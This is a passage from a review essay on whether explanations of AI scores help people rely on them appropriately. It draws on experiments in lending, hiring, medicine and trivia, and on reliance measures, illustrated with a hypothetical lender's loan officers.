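In the opening round of 20 houses, people saw the AI's price, with or without an explanation, and then estimated the true price themselves. Those shown intervals made smaller errors than those shown no explanation, but those shown points or attributions did not clearly do so. Röber and colleagues write of the "superiority" of intervals over the other explanations, but they found no significant difference between the three kinds, so the data only support the claim that intervals are better than no explanation. The round is also a doubtful test of understanding. The AI was mostly better at the task than the participants,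 so anyone who moved towards its price would usually have improved even without understanding why it gave that price.

A second round tested understanding more directly. People saw 20 new houses without the AI's price and had to predict both that price and the true price. The four groups did equally well. Even the interval group had apparently not learned how the AI valued houses.

For the last 30 houses, people chose whether to leave the estimate to the AI or make it themselves. An accurate result improved their chance of a gift card. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but for half of these houses the researchers hid three of the ten facts, and there the difference disappeared. All groups left most of the estimates to the AI.

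This result makes sense if people who lack information rely on the AI regardless of the explanations they have seen. It also limits what a lender can learn from the experiment, because a loan officer who sees only part of a file may rely on the score for that reason alone. An explanation that changed people's behaviour when they had all the facts may not affect her. The experiment also can't show whether the extra reliance was beneficial, since the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy.

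### Explanations in loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano studied a situation closer to the invented lender's. Their 288 participants, who on average reported little experience of approving loans, practised on eight loan applications and then decided on eight more. Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%, either alone or with one of four explanations: attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases, or an if-then rule that covered the application. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was wrong about three of the last eight.

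The researchers expected attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but the results didn't support this at the strict threshold they had set to account for testing several hypotheses. A high stated confidence made people much more likely to follow the AI.

People found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, yet in an unplanned analysis, people who were given counterfactuals made better decisions. On the usual reading of the published coefficients, almost all of that gain came from applications where the AI was wrong, for which the odds of a correct decision more than doubled. Lenders would want that improvement, but the result rests on three applications and needs to be repeated with many more. If it holds up, a lender that chose explanations by asking people which were easiest to understand would have rejected the most useful kind.

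A later paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), combined part of the loan data with data from a similar experiment on screening job applicants, 242 people in all. It compared attributions for the individual case with more general rules or summaries of the model. When the AI was right, people with attributions decided correctly more often. Based on the coefficients, the share of correct decisions rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI expressed low confidence. But a correct decision in these cases meant doing what the AI recommended, so an explanation that was merely persuasive would have produced the same improvement.

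They also looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. The effect of attributions in these cases seemed to depend on how much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When shown attributions, people who enjoy it less copied the AI's mistake less often, while those who enjoy it more copied it more often, perhaps because they find reasons for the AI's answer in the details. However, the finding rests on only 133 decisions and just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.041). The reported percentages also don't match the published coefficients. According to the text, copying fell from 28% to 11% in the first group and rose from 17% to 24% in the second. The coefficients, which seem to refer to the hiring task, imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The directions match, but this evidence is too weak to justify employers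 choosing explanations by personality.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation can be wrong even when the score is right. Suppose the applicant with 510 points would have defaulted, but a faulty program gives her short account history as the main reason. The officer makes the right decision and has no reason to look further. The officer may then start to worry about short histories, and refuse the next newcomer with a spotless record when the score is close to the cutoff. The applicant might wait two years for her account to age, although the main reason was the missed payment.

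In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer and colleagues report an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations that came with correct AI advice led participants to pick up faulty reasoning. According to Baer and colleagues, participants classified buildings by architectural style with the help of written explanations, and those who had read incorrect ones later did worse without the AI. Baer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues on identifying birds, in which wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among people who knew little about birds. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, imperfect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

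The benefits of good explanations may not last. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports an image-classification experiment in which explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI, but brought no notable lasting gain in knowledge. The explanations also made people more likely to repeat the AI's wrong answers. An employer that hopes to train new loan officers by showing them explained scores should therefore test them without the scores after a few months.

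People do sometimes notice bad explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people to judge whether tweets were offensive with AI help, and highlighted either the words that had counted most or random ones. When the program was right 76% of the time, random highlights reduced trust but faithful ones did not. When it was right 97% of the time, both kinds reduced trust. Perhaps the highlights only gave people who already agreed with the verdict something to object to. Anyone can see that "the" and "Tuesday" don't make a tweet offensive, but an officer can't tell by looking whether a missed payment should have lowered a score by 40 points instead of 80.

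### Whether expertise helps

Even a simple, fully visible model may not avoid these difficulties. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to take in. A lender that tested only whether its officers could predict the score would miss this problem.

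People with technical training can also misunderstand explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of explanation tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A loan officer who gets the same chart without training is unlikely to do better.

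Clinicians know the subject matter well even if they know little about the model. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who examine overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep used in diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each worked through about twelve hours of recordings, partly alone, partly with an AI that only marked the arousals, and partly with one that also showed its confidence, its threshold and the signals that had most influenced its result. They used the AI either from the start or to check their own scoring afterwards.

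When the professionals used the explained AI as a later check, it improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the unexplained AI, but it also took them longer. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

With eight participants, one or two unusual people could shift these figures a lot. The transparent version also showed confidence and a threshold, either of which might have helped on its own, so it is hard to credit the explanations. AI help beat unaided scoring when results were measured against the clinical standard used to train the AI. Anyone whose scores move closer to the AI's will tend to do well by that standard, whether or not they understand its reasons. The professionals' willingness to adopt the system doesn't show that they understood it, since people in other experiments felt they understood systems they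 couldn't predict.

Other research on clinicians suggests that the form of an explanation and the reader's experience both matter. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who saw which features of the image had influenced the advice were more accurate, and more open to it, than those who saw a comparison with typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the form of the explanation had affected them, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

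Many explanation tools for medicine have not been tested with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered research up to May 2024 and examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. It excluded 84 papers that had no evaluation with users and another 18 whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background who judged predictions of breast cancer.

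## Measuring whether people rely on the score when they should

A loan officer can understand an explanation and still follow the score in the wrong cases. To find out whether she does, the hypothetical lender has to compare her decisions with the score's recommendations and with what the borrowers later did. Asking officers how much they trust the score, or counting how often they agree with it, would be easier but wouldn't show whether they rely on it at the right times.

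### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Trust ratings give some indication of behaviour. Sun compared people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice, and found a moderate correlation of 0.425. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The lender could use a questionnaire to roughly estimate which officers follow the score most, but not whether they follow it in the right cases, because following bad advice counts towards the correlation as much as following good advice.

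Low ratings are just as hard to interpret. In Sun's experiment, people who used the underlying evidence more tended to rate the AI lower, while those who used its explanations more tended to rate it higher. An officer who reads the bank statements before deciding might look like a problem in a trust survey, even though the lender needs her to read them.

Agreement rates have the advantage of recording what people did. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer after first disagreeing. Both figures rise when people follow more advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Agreement rates also include cases in which the person would have reached the same answer without the AI.

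### One hundred loan files

Suppose a lender takes 100 old loans and hides their outcomes from a loan officer. The officer first decides alone whether she would approve each one. She then sees the score's recommendation and can change her mind.

Before she sees the score, she is right in 76 files and the score is right in 84. The lender runs the test without explanations and then, with comparable officers and files, runs it again with explanations:

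| Who is right at first | Files | Officer right in the end, without explanation | Officer right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Only the score | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Only the officer | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 84 |

Officers keep their answer whenever the score agrees with it, which happens in 68 files. These include the files where both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Without explanations, the officers also switch to the score's answer in 14 files where it is right and 6 where it is wrong, so they agree with it in 88 files. With explanations, they switch in 17 files where it is right and 9 where it is wrong, so they agree with it in 94.

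The explanations led officers to correct three more of their own mistakes and to give up three more right answers, so the officers were right in 84 files with or without them. A manager who tracks accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect, while one who tracks agreement would call them a success.

Those changes don't necessarily cancel out for the lender. If the three corrected mistakes were refusals of people who went on to repay, the lender gains €1,500. If the three new mistakes are loans to people who default, it loses €6,000.

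### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that keep these changes apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which for the loan files come to this:

relative AI reliance = (files where the officer is wrong at first, the score is right, and she switches) / (all files where the officer is wrong at first and the score is right)

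relative self-reliance = (files where the officer is right at first, the score is wrong, and she keeps her answer) / (all files where the officer is right at first and the score is wrong)

In the example, the explanations raise relative AI reliance from 14/20 (70%) to 17/20 (85%) and lower relative self-reliance from 6/12 (50%) to 3/12 (25%). An officer who relied on the score exactly when they should would get 100% on both.

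The gap between the two figures also shows how well officers tell good advice from bad. An officer who switched at random would have no gap, however often she switched. Without explanations, officers switch in 70% of the files where they should and in 50% of those where they shouldn't, a gap of 20 percentage points. With explanations, they switch in 85% and 75%, a gap of 10 points. So the explanations made officers more willing to follow the score but worse at choosing when to follow it.

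Both measures ignore the 68 files where the officer and the score agreed from the start. The older measure of overreliance instead takes all 16 files where the score is wrong and counts how often the officer's final answer is also wrong. Without explanations, that is 10 out of 16, or 63%, but in four of those ten she had made the same mistake before she saw the score. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments that used the older measure and ten that used Schemmer's. Their own formula for overreliance divides the 6 harmful switches by all 32 files with an initial disagreement, which gives 19%. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers divided by to interpret a claim such as "overreliance fell to 19%".

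Officers in the example can make at most 96 right decisions, because in four files the officer and the score are both wrong. To reach 96, they would have to know who was right in all 32 disagreements, and the files may not contain enough information for that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer target, which is how well a rational person would be expected to do with the same information. It then separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. A rational officer who had no idea which recommendations were bad would follow all of them and be right in 84 files. The officers in the example do no better, even though they can partly tell good advice from bad, because they don't switch often enough when the score is right.

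These measures need a record of what the officer thought before she saw the score. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected one, but at a lender that shows the score as soon as the file opens, no such record exists. Asking for this first judgment also changes how people work and can affect how much they rely on the AI.

When people give a number rather than a yes or no, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice. Suppose the officer puts an applicant's chance of default at 20%, sees a score of 35%, and settles on 29%. She has moved 9 of the 15 points, so the score had a weight of 60%. Like agreement, this weight measures only how much the score influenced her. Whether she should have moved depends on which estimate was better.

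### Explanations that increase all kinds of reliance

Real experiments have found a pattern similar to the invented one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with similar examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The directions match the invented example, though the comparison groups differ and the ranges are too wide to show how large either effect is. Seeing similar examples apparently helped people accept good advice and made it harder for them to reject bad advice.

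A measure that researchers call "appropriate reliance" can rise without people getting better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down into parts. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, with no detectable difference in this effect between right and wrong advice. Presumably the overall figure improved because the AI was usually right, so following it more often led to more correct decisions. The researchers warn against reading the gain as a sign that people could tell good advice from bad.

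Any organisation that tests explanations with a good model can miss blind reliance on the score. At the invented lender, officers who followed every recommendation would still be right in 84% of files. The lender would have to look separately at the 16% where the score is wrong to notice that they had stopped using their own judgement.

### What the experiments show when pooled

Experiments on explanations often contradict each other, and a meta-analysis can show what they find on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. The experiments all measured how often people made the right choice in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. Haag included only experiments that gave each kind of help to a different group of people, because people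 who have worked with an explained AI may carry over what they learned when they later work without it.

The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common scale, the standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals within the groups vary:

standardized mean difference = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

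Haag used a version called Hedges' g, which slightly shrinks the figure for small experiments because they would otherwise overstate the effect. If individual officers' results at the invented lender had a standard deviation of 8 files in 100, an effect of 0.5 would mean four more right decisions per 100 files, and an effect of 0.1 less than one.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
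|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

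People with an explained AI did better than people with no AI, with an effect size of 0.52 across about 4,600 participants. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an explained AI did better than about 70% of those who worked alone. This comparison can't show what the explanations contributed, because the people who got them also got the AI's answer. Most of the 0.52 comes from having an AI, so a vendor who quotes it as the benefit of explainability is overstating that benefit.

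Comparing AI with explanations to the same kind of AI without them shows how much the explanations contribute. Across about 7,700 participants, the effect size was 0.09, which means the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people who had only the AI's answer. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. At the invented lender, this would mean about 0.7 more correct decisions per 100 files.

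Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants afterwards. Experiments with a lower risk of bias tended to find smaller benefits. In the 17 low-risk experiments, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant (p = 0.38). It was largest in the high-risk experiments, of which there were only four. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07, which narrowly misses significance. Haag describes the middle group's result as significant too, but its published interval includes zero, so it is safer to treat that result as uncertain.

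Feature attributions were the only kind of explanation with a clear benefit of their own, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). The average for counterfactuals does not support the promising result in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest gain. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Haag could not compare the effects of the AI's accuracy, the quality of the explanations or people's knowledge of AI because too few experiments reported them.

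The variation between experiments matters because a small average can hide large effects in both directions. Five unusual results caused most of this variation, and removing them left the average almost unchanged at 0.10. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Haag cites, covered nine articles and also found a small benefit over AI alone. A lender that expects a large gain from explanations is therefore assuming that its case will be exceptional.

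Haag's result is about accuracy, so explanations may still change people's behaviour. In the 100-file example, the explanations would have no effect on accuracy, even though they halved relative self-reliance.

The 0.52 also doesn't show that a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is compatible with Haag's findings, since advice from a better AI can improve people's decisions a great deal without bringing them up to its level. At the invented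 lender, the score raises officers from 76 right decisions to 84, but the lender would also get 84 by following the score without them.

### When trust ratings and behaviour diverge

Explanations may do more for trust than for decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. But people's behaviour can also change when their stated trust doesn't, as happened in a hiring experiment by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*

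In one study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, on a scale from 0 to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating. For three applicants, the algorithm's rating matched a benchmark that graduate students in organizational psychology had set beforehand. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the algorithm's rating.

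The bad ratings came with equally bad explanations. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English as drawbacks, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected the charts to expose the mistakes, because anyone who compared a chart with the CV could see that they didn't match.

People did notice that something was wrong. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points on average when the algorithm was wrong, compared with 15 when it was right. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who didn't. The charts had no clear effect when the algorithm was right.

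A trust survey would not have detected this. After each applicant, people stated how much they trusted the algorithm, and the charts made almost no difference to their answers. For the wrong ratings, the correlation between having a chart and stated trust was −0.01. The charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so a survey about understanding would have suggested that the charts helped.

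People who reported more trust did stay closer to the algorithm, but their stated trust didn't reflect what the explanations had changed. The finding about the charts comes from an exploratory analysis, and the p-value for the key interaction is printed as below 0.001 but should be about 0.007 according to the published test statistic. The result is still significant, but it needs repeating, ideally with mistakes that are smaller and don't all go in the same direction.

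*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examines why explanations might mislead people. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw feature attributions. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the cars' data so that it got half the cars wrong. Participants received no feedback on how well they were doing.

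On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice did more harm than good. This isn't surprising, since the AI was right only half the time. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. With those two views held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot mistakes but also give them reasons to trust the AI and feel less responsible.

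The experiment shows that people who reported trusting the AI more made more harmful switches, but it leaves open whether explanations were to blame. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who trusted the AI or held it responsible, and they asked about both only after the twelve cars. Some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just followed it. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could well be chance in a group of 200.

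The point about responsibility is still worth testing at a lender. An officer who sees a detailed list of reasons may feel that somebody has already done the thinking, and a questionnaire about trust alone would not detect that.

### Whether the results apply to experts

Professionals may object that little can be learned about them from experiments with members of the public. People recruited online don't know the field, have nothing to lose if they are wrong, and may hurry through the task for the fee. Raees and Papangelis report that nearly half of their 22 experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. A loan officer, by contrast, has seen hundreds of bad loans and will be held responsible for the next one. She should also know more that the score doesn't take into account, so there should be more cases in which she is right and the score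 is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that experience alone doesn't solve the problem. In the hiring experiment, 88 of the 218 participants said they had selected applicants before, and Hunsicker and colleagues found no sign that this experience changed the effect of the explanations. This evidence is limited, because the experience could have been slight and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in a group of that size.

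Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a larger and more telling experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which 457 doctors and other clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they got 73% of the diagnoses right. A good AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations that should have revealed the bias, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Most of the damage from bad advice therefore remained even when clinicians could see what the AI had looked at. The participants were professionals working in their own field, but they were reading cases online, with no patient at risk.

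Expertise may well matter in other ways. Clinical research by Gaube and colleagues suggested that people with less experience may gain more from explanations, so it would be a mistake to apply an effect of 0.09, or any other laboratory figure, directly to loan officers. The experiments do undermine the general claim that explanations make people rely on AI appropriately, so anyone who makes that claim about a particular group of experts needs evidence from that group.

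### Testing an organisation's own staff

The invented lender can get such evidence by testing its own officers on old files, as in the example. It knows only how the loans it granted turned out, so the test will include few of the weakest applications, and officers may do better or worse on those than their test results suggest. The lender can add the cases with planted errors from its comprehension test, for which it knows what recommendation the correct record would have produced.

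The lender will also need more files than it might expect. Only 12 of the 100 files in the example count towards relative self-reliance. If officers keep their answer in 6 of the 12, the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 75%, so a drop to 3 could be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 25%, the lender would need about 58 such cases without explanations and another 58 with them. At 12 per 100, that means nearly 500 files for each version. It would need more if a few officers decide most of the files, because each officer's habits would then have a large effect on the result.

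The lender could save work by choosing more files where the score is wrong, but not too many. Officers who notice that half the recommendations are bad will become more suspicious than they are in their normal work, where 84% are right. Officers who know they are being tested may also read the files more carefully than usual, in which case the results show how well they can judge when to rely on the score rather than how well they normally do.

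## Arranging the work so that the decision-maker checks the score

A loan officer who reads files carefully during a test may go back to skimming them the next day. Checking takes effort, and most checks change nothing because the score is usually right. A lender can arrange the work to make checking easier or to make it harder to skip. The evidence for most of these arrangements is mixed, and in a recent experiment one of the best-known made people accept wrong advice more often.

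### Why people skip explanations

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing the task themselves, or of verifying the AI's answer, against accepting it without effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes verifying easy enough. In two experiments, with 340 and 286 people, explanations that took less effort to use reduced overreliance more. In another, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the pay for a correct answer rose.

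Suppose an officer at the invented lender takes ten minutes to check a file fully, and her checks catch half of the score's mistakes without creating new ones. The score is wrong in 16 of 100 files, so checking all 100 takes her about 17 hours and corrects 8 mistakes. With the usual mix of lost customers and defaults, those corrections are worth about €8,500 to the lender, far more than her pay for those hours. But she gets none of that money, and 92 of her 100 checks change nothing. If her manager counts only how many files she closes, she has good reason to skip the checks.

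*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a related argument by Fok and Weld from 2024, that information about an AI is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the AI's answer. Many explanations don't allow that. For example, "Missed payment: −80" doesn't show the bank's mistake, so the officer still has to search the file, and the check still takes ten minutes. A button beside the −80 that opened the payment record and any letters about it might cut the check to three minutes, and the 8 corrections would take 300 minutes instead of 1,000.

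People do skip explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person judged 15 students, first alone and then with an AI's answer, which for most of them came with an explanation. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people they tested this way didn't follow it. Some may have read the instruction and refused, but the short times suggest that most never saw it.

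People also spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer. This is efficient when the answer is right, but an officer who works this way will also look less closely at files where she and the score have made the same mistake.

### Deciding before seeing the score

A lender can hide the score until the officer has entered her own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in 2021 as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept advice. One of the others delayed the AI's answer, and the other let people choose whether to see it. According to Spillner and colleagues, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to decide first.

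A newer study, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found instead that deciding before seeing the AI's answer increased overreliance. It used the same task about university students, with an AI that was wrong about 4 of the 15 students. Of the 298 people who finished, about half saw the AI's answer at once and half had to decide first. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 58% higher in the group that decided first (p = 0.001), whether or not people saw explanations. The abstract understates this result, reporting only that there was no evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance.

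The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards, but they did not test this. The result is based on only four wrong recommendations, and the participants had nothing at stake. A loan officer who answers for her bad loans might defend her first decision more strongly. So lenders can't assume that the arrangement protects against wrong scores, though the experiment doesn't show that it would do harm at a lender.

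Deciding before seeing the AI's answer took people 16.4 minutes in total, compared with 13.8 minutes when they saw it at once, a difference of about ten seconds per student. The difference would be larger with loan files, which take longer to judge than a short table of grades. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step arrangement mainly to study how people and the AI complement each other, and showing the AI's answer at once in daily work. The invented lender could do both by asking for a first decision on a sample of files and showing the AI's answer at once on the rest. The sample would give it the data to measure reliance.

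Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make a mistake harder to correct. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with two AI teammates. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. The teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

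### Prompting people to reflect

Another approach is to interrupt people after they have seen the advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 participants 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids. In one aid, the AI asked questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion, and another asked them to state their own confidence. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence did.

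With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. According to the paper's abstract, two other aids, written explanations and a chart of past performance, improved accuracy, but the detailed results seem to show no significant gain for either.

The published table appears to show that people gave up 94 of 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. They apparently could not tell good advice from bad. Prompting people to think harder may not help much with this, because it gives them no new facts about the case.

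### Choosing the explanation by the person's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried showing different explanations to people who trusted the AI a lot and people who trusted it little. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems, deciding first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

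Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they rated their trust in it as high, and 8% when they rated it lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons in favour of the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. An officer who trusted the score highly might be given something specific to check, such as "This applicant lost most of her points because of the missed payment, but the bank may have recorded it by mistake."

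When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (the rates of overreliance and underreliance added together) by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" is the top of that range. When trust was high, opposing explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%. Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect.

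Each group had only 20 doctors, so the size of the effect among professionals is uncertain. A lender would also struggle to copy the method. Participants found out at once whether the AI had been right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out, if she ever does. The method also requires a measure of how much she trusts the AI. The researchers could not estimate this accurately from people's behaviour, so the lender would have to keep asking her.

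The method can also backfire when an officer doubts a score that is wrong, because the software will show her reasons to accept it. The experiments suggest that the method does more good than harm on average, but an officer who learned that her doubts triggered arguments for the score would have a fair reason to trust the system less.

### Showing the evidence beside the score

The effort account is a reason to put the evidence within easy reach. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in the *Show me the evidence* experiment that produced the 0.425 correlation between trust ratings and behaviour described earlier. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Participants could open two documents that the AI had used, each by clicking a box on the same screen. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the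 AI's verdict or call for more research.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, though the task also encouraged people to open the documents.

Some people relied on the explanation instead of checking the evidence. Among those who got no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. A summary saves time, but an officer who reads "the applicant missed a payment" may feel no need to open the bank record that would show a mistake.

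Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. The documents may have helped them do this, but everyone had them, so the experiment has no comparison with people who lacked them. Calling for more research also had no downside for participants, whereas a loan officer who does so has to make time for it.

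Evidence can also seem more reliable than it is. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. In the trivia matches, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams drop wrong answers 12% more often. But Gor and colleagues found that people also trusted features such as quotations, which did not predict whether the AI was right. A lender should therefore show the whole payment record with its source and date, not just a quoted line that supports the score.

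### Splitting the advice by source

An officer might also want to see what each kind of data suggests on its own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, based on photographs and technical details, and half also saw a separate verdict based on each alone. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars.

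| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Overrode a wrong AI, separate verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Overrode a wrong AI, separate verdicts disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The extra detail made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. All of the harm came from cars where the two separate verdicts agreed. People apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share errors. People's decisions didn't change when the verdicts conflicted, though the conflict could have warned them.

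The hypothetical lender could make the same mistake by showing one verdict from the bank's data and another from a credit bureau. If the bank had sent its false record of a missed payment to the bureau, the two verdicts would agree because of the same error. The researchers propose showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means, but whether this helps has yet to be tested.

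### Deciding which files to check closely

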